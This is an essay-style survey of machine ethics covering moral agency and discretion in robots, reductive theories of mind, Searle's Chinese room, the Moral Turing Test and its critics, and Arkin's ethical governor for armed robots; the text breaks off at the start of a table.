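# Ethical robots, moral discretion and reductive models of the human mind

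## What moral discretion in a robot would mean

An ethical robot is a machine designed to act rightly as well as efficiently. The field that studies such machines is called machine ethics, robot ethics or computational ethics, among other names, and draws on computer science and moral philosophy. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article. The ethics of technology is older, but it used to focus on how technology affects human lives. Misselhorn (2022) points out in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that nobody who debated nuclear power considered the reactor a possible moral agent. That possibility came up only when engineers began to build machines that act without supervision in situations where people can get hurt.

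A care robot, a driverless car or an armed drone can run into a situation that its programmers did not foresee, where its instructions may not help. A person in that position uses judgement. Whether a robot could do the same depends partly on engineering and partly on what human judgement is, because nobody can say whether a machine matches human judgement without some account of it.

### Agents, patients and two kinds of autonomy

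A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold to account for them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A normal adult is both. A newborn baby is only a patient, since people can wrong it but don't blame it for crying. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, associate responsibilities with the agent and rights with the patient. The dispute over moral discretion concerns robots as agents, so one can take a side in it without deciding whether a robot has rights.

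Philosophers disagree about how much agency requires. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe two proposals in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. Kenneth Himma holds that an agent must have intentional mental states, which are states about something, such as beliefs and aims. A moral agent must also be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require less. They call an agent "accountable" for an outcome if it is the source of the outcome and the outcome is open to moral assessment, and they reserve "responsible" for agents that also had the right mental states. A machine with no mind could be accountable in their sense, so some apparent disagreements about robots are only about the meaning of "accountable".

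"Artificial moral agent" is the usual term for a machine built to reason about moral questions and act on the result without a human deciding each case. Calling a machine this does not mean it meets Himma's conditions. Working where lives are at stake does not make a machine an artificial moral agent either. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a therapy dog in a home for the elderly, which handlers train to be safe and reliable but nobody expects to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, a program that estimates the risk of a heart attack from an emergency caller's breathing and speech, while the human operator still makes the decision.

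The word "autonomy" causes confusion because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. By that standard, Formosa and Ryan explain, a robotic vacuum cleaner is autonomous, and so is a car that drives many routes and reacts to what it encounters, but a robot that follows a single pre-programmed route or is steered by remote control is not. Philosophers use the word to mean governing oneself by reasons. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes Kant's strict version as the capacity to act in accordance with objective morality and not under the influence of desires. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* mentions a looser version, the ability to live by one's own moral convictions.

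The vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the engineers' sense but not in the philosophers'. A soldier whose officer directs every step by radio has almost no autonomy in the engineers' sense, yet he can still weigh an order and refuse it. An "autonomous weapon system", a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, is autonomous in the same sense as the vacuum cleaner. Whether any machine could also have the soldier's kind of autonomy is a separate question.

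### Moral discretion

Moral discretion is the capacity to decide what is right when one's rules do not cover a case, conflict with each other or require the wrong action. The three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction provide simple examples of these problems. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The laws do not cover whether to keep a promise when breaking it would harm nobody. If two people are drowning and the robot can reach only one, its duties under the first law conflict. James Moor observes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that the first law can also require the wrong action. Taken literally, it might lead household robots to roam the world preventing harm, or make a robot assistant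 obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

A robot needs discretion only where its rules, including those that rank other rules, don't settle what it should do or lead it to act wrongly. Obeying rules, even intricate ones, takes no discretion. For example, a robot that refuses an order to injure somebody is applying Asimov's second law, which ranks the ban on injuring humans above obedience to orders.

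A robot can choose among permitted options without exercising moral discretion. A chess program ranks legal moves by the chance of winning, and a delivery robot may choose between two lawful streets by travel time. Such choices can be clever, but they have no moral content because they are based on these measures. A decision counts as moral discretion only if it responds to something in the situation that matters morally, such as a person's suffering or a promise.

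Unpredictability is no better a sign of moral discretion. The engineers behind AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may have no idea what move it will make next. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that this raises no moral problem, because nothing outside the game depends on the move. *Robot as Legal Person* adds that machines under direct human control can also produce unpredictable results. Conversely, a conscientious person can be wholly predictable, as when her friends know that she will return a wallet she has found.

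In law and administration, "discretion" often means latitude that a superior grants, as when a statute leaves the sentence to the judge. Moral discretion here means an ability, which a being can have without permission to use it. In Moor's example, a robot might be competent to decide what a woman should eat for her next meal, but she would still be justified in preferring to decide for herself. He thinks permission makes more sense where people have done badly, as in the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, where a robot might have distributed aid more competently and with less bias. Showing that a robot has discretion is therefore only part of showing that people should let it use that discretion.

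### Moor's four levels

Moor sorted ethical machines into four kinds, a scheme that later writers have widely used. The weakest kind is the *ethical-impact agent*, any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Formosa and Ryan point out that a kettle that can burn your hand also qualifies, and they doubt that "agent" is the right word for it.

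An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. Moor's examples are a cash machine, which must pay out the right sum, and a device that warns pilots when the ground is near. The cash machine acts as an honest bank teller would, though nothing in its program represents honesty.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and uses them to decide what to do. Asimov's robots are fictional examples. Formosa and Ryan suggest a much cruder example, a driverless car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program equates the right act with the one that maximises total happiness. They think engineers could probably already build a very simple version, but treat whether anyone should build one as a separate question.

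A *full ethical agent* makes moral judgements across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor allows in an earlier paper, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), that the step from implicit to explicit agent may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines a moral agent, so one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. The scheme is still in use despite this objection. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

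Discretion begins at the explicit level, though some explicit agents lack it. A cash machine that refuses money to someone in an emergency has nothing else on which to base its decision. Moor describes an explicit agent as having more to draw on, since it can work out a reasonable resolution when its principles conflict. The car that counts pedestrians is explicit but lacks this ability. It has only one principle, so it will count heads even when that is the wrong way to decide. To recognize that a clear rule gives the wrong answer, a machine would need some understanding of the rule's purpose, which is more demanding than settling a conflict between two rules.

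Formosa and Ryan divide explicit agents by scope. Some handle the moral problems of a single domain, such as medical advice. A fully general one could handle moral situations its designers had never considered. Formosa and Ryan call this the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent, meaning it would do what a full agent does but without consciousness.

### Two senses of "feasible"

Computational ethics is the attempt to represent moral reasoning in a form a machine can carry out. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who treat the phrase as another name for machine ethics, found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. Top-down designs code a moral theory or a set of rules into the machine to apply to each case. Bottom-up designs train the machine on many cases judged by experts or the public, so that it can generalise to new ones. Hybrid designs combine coded principles with learning, as in Ronald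 Arkin's work on an ethical governor for armed robots.

Asking whether this project is feasible can mean asking whether a robot could consistently act as a good agent would, even in cases the rules don't cover. It can also mean asking whether a robot could be a moral agent, with its own reasons and responsibility for what it does. Misselhorn calls the first functional moral agency and the second full moral agency. She thinks machines can have the first but doubts they will ever have the second.

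Misselhorn uses a distinction of Kant's to place the functional kind of moral agency. A prudent merchant who deals fairly because it is good for business acts according to duty, but not out of duty. Misselhorn argues that an explicit moral agent does better than the merchant, because it must recognise the morally relevant features of a situation as such and respond to them. It still falls short of Kant's dutiful person, since it has no will and no inclinations that could pull against the moral law. When Moor writes that explicit agents act "from" ethics and not merely according to it, he means this middle position, which is much weaker than acting out of duty.

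Moor's main argument for feasibility is an analogy with chess. A chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, yet it plays well because it only needs to get adequate information about the game and process it well. He sees no reason why ethical decisions should be different. The analogy is persuasive for the first sense of "feasible" but much less so for the second. A critic of ethical robots will say that morality differs from chess because people commonly judge an act partly by the reason behind it, while the strength of a chess move doesn't depend on who makes it or why.

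The functional sense of moral agency leaves open whether a machine's status as a moral agent depends on people. Misselhorn's own test case is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help, and that keeps running after the human race has died out. In her view it would then no longer be a moral agent, because its status depended on people who could interpret its outputs as recognising a crisis and offering help. The last surviving human, by contrast, would remain a moral agent until death.

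### Orwell and the man holding up his trousers

George Orwell fought on the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. In *Looking back on the Spanish war* (1943), he recalls going out before dawn with another man to snipe at the Fascist trenches outside Huesca. The lines were three hundred yards apart, too far for their old rifles, so they crept to a ditch about a hundred yards from the enemy. Nobody appeared. They stayed too long, and by daylight they had two hundred yards of open beet field behind them. Then Republican aeroplanes came over, whistles blew in the Fascist trench, and a man jumped out and ran along the top of the parapet in full view, presumably with a message for an officer. He was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands.

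Orwell did not shoot. He was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at that distance, and he was thinking mainly of getting back while the enemy watched the sky. But he also held his fire "partly because of that detail about the trousers". He had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". He says the incident proves "nothing very much", because such things happen all the time in all wars.

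In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer discusses the episode alongside four similar ones, including a soldier taking a bath and an officer lighting a cigarette. The rules of war permitted the shot in every case. Walzer thinks these refusals to shoot are rooted in a moral recognition, but he also notices that Orwell writes that you don't feel like shooting at such a man, which is different from saying that you shouldn't.

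Seen from the Fascist trench, Orwell only took one of two permitted options, and the man would also have lived if Orwell had missed or his rifle had jammed. If the refusal was an exercise of moral discretion, it was because Orwell saw something about the man and treated it as a reason not to fire, even though his rules allowed him to fire and he was there to do so.

Philosophers have since put a robot in the ditch. Alex Leveringhaus, whose argument Misselhorn reports, holds that guilt, compassion and mercy enable soldiers to refrain from killing a legitimate target, and that a machine would fire without hesitation. A designer can reply that the machine needs only a better program, one that detects when an enemy poses no immediate threat and withholds fire. Both are arguing in the same form:

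1. When Orwell held his fire, he was doing a certain thing.
2. A robot can do that thing, or it cannot.
3. So a robot can exercise moral discretion of the kind Orwell showed, or it cannot.

If Orwell registered some facts about a target and let them outweigh an instruction to shoot, the designer has a difficult but ordinary engineering problem. If he recognised another man as a creature like himself, the robot must be the kind of thing that can have fellow creatures, and a better detector would not obviously make it one. The two sides could agree on everything the robot would do at Huesca, including lowering its rifle, and still disagree about whether it has moral discretion, because they start from different versions of the first premise.

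## Reductive models of the human mind and what they imply for robots

In a reductive model of the mind, human judgement is nothing more than some simpler thing. Science has successfully reduced other things, such as the heat of a gas to the motion of its molecules. A reductive model of judgement would settle what Orwell was doing when he held his fire. If he was only carrying out a computation, a robot that carries out the same computation does what he did.

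### Five reductive claims

*Physicalism* is the view that the mind is physical. If it is true, Orwell's recognition of a fellow creature was an event in his brain and body that involved no soul.

*Computational functionalism* is the view that the mind is a computation. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and pull away, whatever the creature is made of. The computational version adds that a program can specify everything a mental state does, so a brain and a computer running the same program would have the same mind.

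According to the *rule-following view*, judging a case morally means applying moral rules to it. Arkin comes close to this view in an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, where he says he wants robots to "dispassionately apply" the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He thinks the law is clear and that the hard part, for both robots and humans, is understanding the situation.

On the *maximising view*, an agent is a set of beliefs and preferences, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value. Its beliefs supply the probability *p* of each outcome *o* given an action *a*, its preferences supply the value *u* of that outcome, and the expected value of the action is

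EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*).

Suppose a rescue robot is programmed to maximise the expected number of lives saved. A 90 per cent chance of saving one person is worth 0.9, and a 50 per cent chance of saving three is worth 1.5, so the robot tries to save the three. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, "inherently algorithmic", and notes that researchers have programmed a version that counts only pleasure and pain. The maximising view is broader than consequentialism, since an agent could also maximise its own wealth.

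Finally, the *behavioural view* equates moral competence with correct outward behaviour. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), a survey of the field, includes three conditions that John Sullins sets for a robot to be a moral agent. The robot must be largely independent of its programmers and operators, observers must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility to others. Sullins does not require it to be a person. An observer could check the last two conditions from the robot's behaviour alone. A functionalist would also want to examine how it works inside, because two machines can behave alike but have different internal processes.

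None of these five claims follows from the other four. For each one, there is a consistent position that rejects it and keeps the rest:

| Claim rejected | How someone can reject it and accept the other four |
|---|---|
| Physicalism | The mind is an immaterial soul, and a soul can run a program as well as a brain can. |
| Computational functionalism | Having a mind depends on the chemistry of the brain. A computer running the same program would have no mind, though it might behave just as well. |
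| Rule-following view | The brain computes its preferences from billions of connection strengths, and no set of moral rules describes the result. |
| Maximising view | The brain runs a program that goes through a list of prohibitions and takes the first permitted action. It never weighs one outcome against another. |
| Behavioural view | Two agents always behave alike. One works out what to do by applying the right rule, the other looks up every response in an enormous table, and only the one that works it out is competent. |

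Someone can accept computational functionalism without accepting the rule-following view. A program is a set of rules, but the rule-following view concerns moral rules, which are about things like prisoners and promises. A person could do all the arithmetic of a trained neural network by hand without ever coming across a rule about prisoners.

Thinkers combine these views in different ways. The philosopher John Searle regards the brain as a biological machine but denies that running a program is enough for having a mind. Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) describes research in neuroscience and dynamical systems theory that undermines the idea that the mind is fundamentally a digital computer. Allen, also a philosopher, still works on moral machines because that research has also improved computer simulations of intelligent agents. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson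 and colleagues, 2021) discusses a programme that aims to show that ethics is "representable and computable" but does not take the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour as its model. That claim about ethics could be true even if no human mind worked that way.

### The argument from physicalism

The main argument that a robot could exercise moral judgement starts from physicalism:

1. Human beings make moral judgements.
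2. Human beings are physical systems.
3. A computer can reproduce any physical system in as much detail as necessary.
4. Whatever reproduces a being that judges morally also judges morally.
5. So a machine could judge morally.

People often leave out the fourth line. *Can Machines Become Moral?*, an article by the philosopher Don Howard in Big Questions Online, drew even shorter versions from readers. One wrote that machines can obviously become moral, "since we are machines" and we are moral. If "machine" means any physical system, a physicalist would agree, but the argument then shows only that human beings can be moral, which would be true even if no computer ever could be.

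Whether humans make moral judgements depends on how strictly "judgement" is defined. According to Howard, defenders of machines that learn their ethics argue that people normally act from habit and give reasons only when asked. Dorobantu and Wilks, in *Moral Orthoses*, likewise think that the ethical workings of current learning algorithms are about as inscrutable as those of people. A critic who requires explicit reasoning from a robot may find that most humans fail the same test. This argument assumes only that people make moral judgements in the ordinary sense of the term.

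Dualists, who think the mind is non-physical, reject the premise that human beings are physical systems. Without that premise the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. Alan Turing answered a religious version of the objection in 1950 by suggesting that God could give a soul to a machine, much as he gives one to a child.

Even a physicalist has to decide how much of the physical world a model of the mind should include. Truthout's *On Roboethics and the Robotic Human* argues that a complete map of the brain and nervous system would not be enough to reproduce moral wisdom, because people acquire it over a lifetime among other people. Programmers would have to build "an entire world" in which robots could do the same. This argument, which doesn't depend on the existence of a soul, implies that they may have to reproduce a person with a body, a history and a society rather than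 a brain alone.

The premise that computers can reproduce physical systems does not depend on computational functionalism. Meteorologists, for example, simulate hurricanes without assuming that hurricanes are computations. But the premise is an unproven hypothesis about nature, and a simulation detailed enough to capture a person might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. It is also unclear what would count as success. When a reader suggested that some combination of hardware and software must be able to replicate human beings perfectly, Howard replied that he was not sure "perfect replication" was a well-defined concept.

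Howard thinks that what artificial intelligence can do is always an empirical question. He cites Auguste Comte, who claimed in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of, just as scientists were developing the spectroscopic methods that did so. Such failed predictions are a good reason to distrust claims that computers will never do some particular task. They are a weaker argument against Searle, whose objection would stand even if computers could do every task.

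### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle disputes the fourth line of the argument, that whatever reproduces a judging being also judges. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with rule books written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes other characters out. The answers convince native speakers that the person understands Chinese, yet the person understands none of it. A computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good its answers are.

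Searle distinguishes simulating a thing from having it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no reason why a simulation of a mind should think.

Functionalists reply that this depends on what is being simulated. Simulated rain is not wet, but a computer that simulates a clerk doing sums really adds, and one that simulates a chess player really plays chess. Anything that follows the right steps is adding, whatever it is made of. Functionalists think understanding and judgement are like addition, while Searle thinks they are more like digestion, which a simulated stomach cannot do. These examples don't settle which comparison is right, because each side has chosen cases that already fit its view.

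A second functionalist reply is that the person in the room is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rule books and do everything in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still would not understand a word of Chinese. A functionalist can insist that the person's head would then contain two sets of thoughts, with the English speaker unaware of the Chinese ones. This sounds absurd, but so does memorising enough rules to hold any conversation in Chinese, and our intuitions about such a person may be unreliable.

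Howard's own first reply is that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that it simply is the competence such a machine has. That is a fair warning against overconfidence, but for the same reason nobody can assert that the machine is conscious. His second reply, that Searle had rule-based programs in mind while recent successes such as AlphaGo come from neural networks, is less convincing. A network running on an ordinary computer is also a long list of arithmetic instructions, which the person in the room could work through by hand.

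Searle's argument does not rule out moral agency in the functional sense, because he grants that the room gives the right answers. Misselhorn defines artificial morality as the attempt to model or simulate human moral decision-making, which Searle could accept as a sensible project. A robot running a simulation of Orwell might lower its rifle at Huesca and spare the man with the trousers, but if Searle is right, it would still not have recognised anybody. Whether a moral agent must be conscious is a further dispute.

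### The Moral Turing Test

Allen came to the subject as a philosopher of mind with training in artificial intelligence. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalls that he and the ethicist Gary Varner first asked whether a machine could compute ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. He, Varner and Jason Zinser then wrote *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), which proposed the Moral Turing Test.

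In Turing's original test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral Turing test restricts the conversation to morality. The machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than they would by chance. The test is attractive because people can use it without first agreeing on whether Kant's or Bentham's ethical theory is right.

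Allen, Varner and Zinser saw two difficulties with the test. It rewards skill at talking about morality, which is different from acting well, and a machine might fail because it behaved recognisably better than a human would. They therefore suggested a comparative version. Judges read paired descriptions of a human's action and a machine's action, with no clues to which is which, and decide whether one agent acted less morally than the other. The machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral agent significantly more often than the human.

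This version is also flawed, because it adds up results over many cases. A machine could still pass if it did slightly better than people in ninety-nine cases and something monstrous in the hundredth.

One can use such a test without accepting the behavioural view, just as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of infection without thinking that infection is nothing but fever. *The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends the test as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally, meaning that passing is enough to show that it does, while failing leaves the matter open. The behavioural view is stronger because it holds that moral competence consists in the behaviour itself. On this stronger view, it makes no sense to wonder whether a machine that would always pass might still lack moral competence.

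*Passing the Moral Turing Test* argues that if principles from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can explain human moral thinking, then designers can reuse those principles to build systems that pass the test. Its example is a simple simulated environment in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Kant's prudent merchant, who deals fairly because it is profitable, would also do well there. As long as fairness remains profitable, his customers cannot tell him from an honest man by his conduct.

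Robert Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* proposes a different test, for whether machines are moral patients. It starts with a dilemma in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, then replaces one of them with an artificial intelligence. If the choice is still a real dilemma, the machine has moral standing comparable to a human being's. Sparrow argues that if certain cognitive capacities are what make something a person, future machines will probably pass. As with the Moral Turing Test, the result depends largely on what we have already decided people are.

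### Fitting ethics to the machine

Several critics think this prior decision is the mistake. In their view, engineers have redescribed morality as something a machine can do, rather than discovering that a machine can do it.

Anthony Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, takes the word "thinking" as his precedent. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers believes that computer science and cognitive science have since pushed people towards treating thinking as a kind of computation, and that the word no longer implies thoughtfulness, insight or wisdom. He writes that his mobile phone may be smart, but he does not consider it thoughtful, insightful or wise.

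Beavers expects the same to happen to morality. Designers cannot implement Kant's ethics or utilitarianism as they stand, partly because a machine has no good way to tell which of countless facts matter to a moral decision. They turn to designs they can judge by output, and the Moral Turing Test makes output the official standard. Conscience and moral feeling then become only one way of being a moral agent, and the difference between Moor's explicit and full ethical agents disappears. Responsibility is reduced to causing something, in the way a storm is responsible for a fallen tree. Beavers calls the result ethical nihilism because nothing inside the agent holds it to account any more. Jeffrey White reads him as calling for a reinvention of traditional ethics to avoid this outcome.

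Guilt is a good test of the worry. Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009) introduces Arkin's "ethical adaptor", a component modelled on human guilt for use in military robots. Guilt makes people less likely to repeat a harm, and software could do the same for a robot without the robot feeling anything. Beavers would say that if people came to call this guilt, they would have lost the part of guilt that matters.

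Beavers's argument has a gap, however. People can use a test that ignores inner life without believing that inner life is irrelevant to morality. Moor can build explicit agents and judge them by what they do while insisting that full agents have something more. Nihilism follows only if people go on to accept the behavioural view. Beavers predicts that they will, and the history of the word "thinking" gives his prediction some support.

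In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, Charles Rubin (2011) argues that judging by output doesn't even work on its own terms. He examines *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the safety of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky hoped to build a machine that would learn to be friendly, so that he would not have to define friendliness in advance. He also thought it did not matter whether the machine had human motives. On Rubin's reading, Yudkowsky thinks a robot can be friendly, just as it can smile, by a process quite unlike the human one. Rubin objects that if only behaviour counts, somebody must know which behaviour to count as friendly, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid specifying.

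The objection is weaker than it looks, since parents can teach a child to be kind without defining kindness, because they recognise it when they see it. A machine's teachers likewise need to be competent judges but do not need a theory. Rubin is right that the standard then comes from human judgement, which exists before any machine reproduces it. A machine that learns from its programmers will also pick up their confusions and disagreements. He notes that Wallach and Allen worry about the legal liability of a machine that reasons about morality only as well as the average person.

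Rubin's objection is stronger against machines that are supposed to surpass us. If such a machine did something that looked wrong, people could not tell whether it had made a mistake or understood something they had not. We might ask whether a human adviser meant well, but Yudkowsky's machine has no motives we would recognise. It could display all its calculations, but Rubin doubts that anyone could follow them in a lifetime, or that following them would show the decision to be right in our moral terms.

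Jutta Weber (2009), in *Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines*, treats the talk of ethical machines as rhetoric. In later work (abstract reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*), she and Lucy Suchman argue that autonomy is an effect of how people talk and work, and in particular of where they draw the line between humans and machines, rather than something a human or a machine has by itself. *Crossing the line* also gives an example from an Israeli trade fair in 2014, where Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries described a drone that destroys itself along with its target as one that "thinks and decides for itself". He said one advantage was that the operator does not have to deal with "all sorts of dilemmas". Saying that the drone "decides" makes the dilemma seem to be no longer the operator's, although someone designed the drone and someone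 launched it.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, argues that "decision making" is the wrong term for what an autonomous weapon does, and that opponents depend on the term when they object that machines lack moral judgement. If the weapon doesn't decide anything, it can't be faulted for deciding without judgement. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller, replies that these weapons deserve scrutiny whatever we call what they do, because they change the role of the humans who used to decide.

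The political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that debates about whether robots could kill more ethically than humans often conflate "efficiency with morality and legality with ethicality", in the words of Queen Mary University of London's *The ethics of violent technologies*. A maximiser delivers efficiency and a rule-follower delivers legality, so someone who already accepts the maximising or the rule-following view will see no conflation. Schwarz's complaint, like the others, therefore depends on whether those views are true.

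### Discovery or change of subject

A defender of ethical robots can admit that the meaning of a word has shifted but deny that anything is lost. Heat once seemed to be a fluid, and redescribing it as molecular motion was a drastic change but also a discovery. Some people think that thinking, likewise, was computation all along and that the computer enabled us to see this. Moral judgement could also turn out to be computation.

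The new description of heat was a discovery because it explained what people already knew about heat, such as that it spreads from hot things to cold ones and that gases expand when they get hotter. A new description that leaves out facts that don't fit is about something else. By that standard, computational descriptions of thinking have had mixed success. They explain a lot about arithmetic, chess and planning, but Beavers can still object that they don't account for wisdom.

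People care about motives when they make moral judgements, which is awkward for the behavioural view. We admire Orwell for choosing not to shoot a helpless enemy, but we wouldn't if his rifle had jammed. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that motives matter because they help predict what someone will do next, since a man who spares an enemy out of fellow feeling is likely to do it again. This explains a good deal, but people also condemn malice that never leads to action, such as that of someone who spends years hoping for a neighbour's ruin and dies without acting on it. Either we judge more than behaviour, or the reduction gives us reason to think this condemnation is mistaken.

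The critics also overstate how far engineers have bent ethics to suit their machines. Bentham published his calculus of pleasure and pain in 1789, long before there were robots to program. A utilitarian who programs it into one implements a theory that philosophers had already defended on its merits. Howard goes further and regards research on ethical machines as a laboratory for studying human moral competence, since "you never understand something really well until you try to build it". He points out that most people once thought slavery was natural and justified, and he sees no reason in principle why machines could not help us correct other moral mistakes.

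Truthout raises the opposite possibility, that describing judgement as calculation will become accurate because people change to fit the description. If schools, employers and governments treat judgement this way for long enough, people may come to resemble programmed robots. A reductive model could then describe them accurately without showing what judgement was before they changed.

### Two invalid inferences

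The fact that people make judgments with physical brains is no evidence that a particular robot can do the same. Some enthusiasts nonetheless reason that because brains are physical and can judge, a given robot will be able to judge once its programmers have finished with it. Similarly, the fact that birds are physical and can fly doesn't show that a particular machine can fly. Even following the laws of war is demanding, as Schieman (2022) explains in *LAWS and the Law*. The rules are of many different kinds, their terms change meaning with context, and applying them can require reasoning about almost anything one knows.

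Howard writes that humans are "literally neural nets" whose dispositions have been shaped by learning. At most, this shows that some neural network can judge morally. Artificial neural networks resemble brains a little, but only testing can show whether a particular one can judge morally.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute one reductive model and conclude that no machine could exercise judgment. Truthout argues that people do not acquire wisdom as a set of rules, facts or algorithms, and infers that no one could reduce it to numbers. Even if wisdom does not consist of rules, a machine might acquire it in some other way. The article partly concedes this when it says that a robot that deepened its understanding through practice with others would be almost indistinguishable from a human.

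Refuting all five claims would not prove machine judgement impossible either. It would show that judgement is more than any of these simpler things, but a machine might still have whatever else judgement requires. To prove impossibility, a critic has to name something that judgement requires and show that no machine can have it. Searle's argument has this form, though it applies only to machines that are said to have a mind because of the program they run.

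The philosopher Jonathan Dancy avoids the mistake in a published exchange with Allen. Dancy rejects the rule-following view, arguing that competent people judge case by case whether someone has been negligent, because there are no general criteria to apply. He nevertheless thinks that connectionist machines (neural networks) might learn from earlier cases much as children do under guidance. Engineers might then copy the finished skill from one machine to another, which nobody can do with people. When Allen took him to mean that we have no idea how to build machines with subtle judgement, Dancy replied that he had said only that we have no idea how to build machines that follow moral principles in the right sort of way.

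## The ethical governor, a design for a robot that obeys the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build an armed robot that would obey the existing laws of war. This was an easier task than building a machine that follows moral principles in the right sort of way. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, in *Mors ex Machina*, quote him as saying that the robot should apply the beliefs about the morality of lethal force that humanity has already laid down, rather than "derive its own beliefs".

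Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. By 2009 he and two colleagues, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had a working prototype of its main component, the ethical governor. They named it after James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software chooses a lethal action, the governor can allow it, change how the robot carries it out or block it, but it never initiates an attack.

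### From sensor reading to permission to fire

The governor stores each rule as a database record. The record shows whether the rule forbids or requires lethal force, which law or order it comes from, and whether it is active on the current mission. It also contains a plain-language explanation for the human operator and a logical condition for the program, such as "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both parts of this condition are true, the rule forbids the attack.

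Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the database from one mission to the next, and the design requires two-key permission to change them. The rules of engagement, which govern when troops may or must use force, change with the mission.

The governor evaluates an attack only if humans have authorised the robot to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility. The evaluation has five steps.

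1. The perception system assigns the target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and gives a number for how certain it is.
2. The governor compares this certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
3. The governor checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack. If the target is a soldier who has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take him prisoner.
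4. The governor looks for an obligation, a rule that requires lethal force in this situation. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.
5. A proportionality routine looks for a way to attack that keeps the expected damage within a set limit. If there is none, the governor blocks the attack.

Let λ be the certainty and τ the threshold. Let *D*(*a*) be the damage that the routine expects from attack *a*, and *L*(*n*) the most damage allowed for a target of military necessity *n*. The robot may carry out *a* only if

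λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and *D*(*a*) ≤ *L*(*n*).

The governor is stricter than the law because it blocks every lethal action that is permitted but not required. A human soldier may shoot at an enemy soldier even when no rule requires him to.

Under the laws of war, an attack is disproportionate if the harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The governor's routine starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards the positions from which releasing that weapon would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, the routine repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

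Arkin's team made up the figures for each weapon. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a 500-pound bomb has a 90 per cent chance of success and can harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet, and a chain gun has a 2 per cent chance and a radius of one foot. The routine finds the least harmful way to use the first weapon that causes acceptable damage, then stops without trying weaker weapons that might do less harm.

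How much damage is acceptable depends on the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
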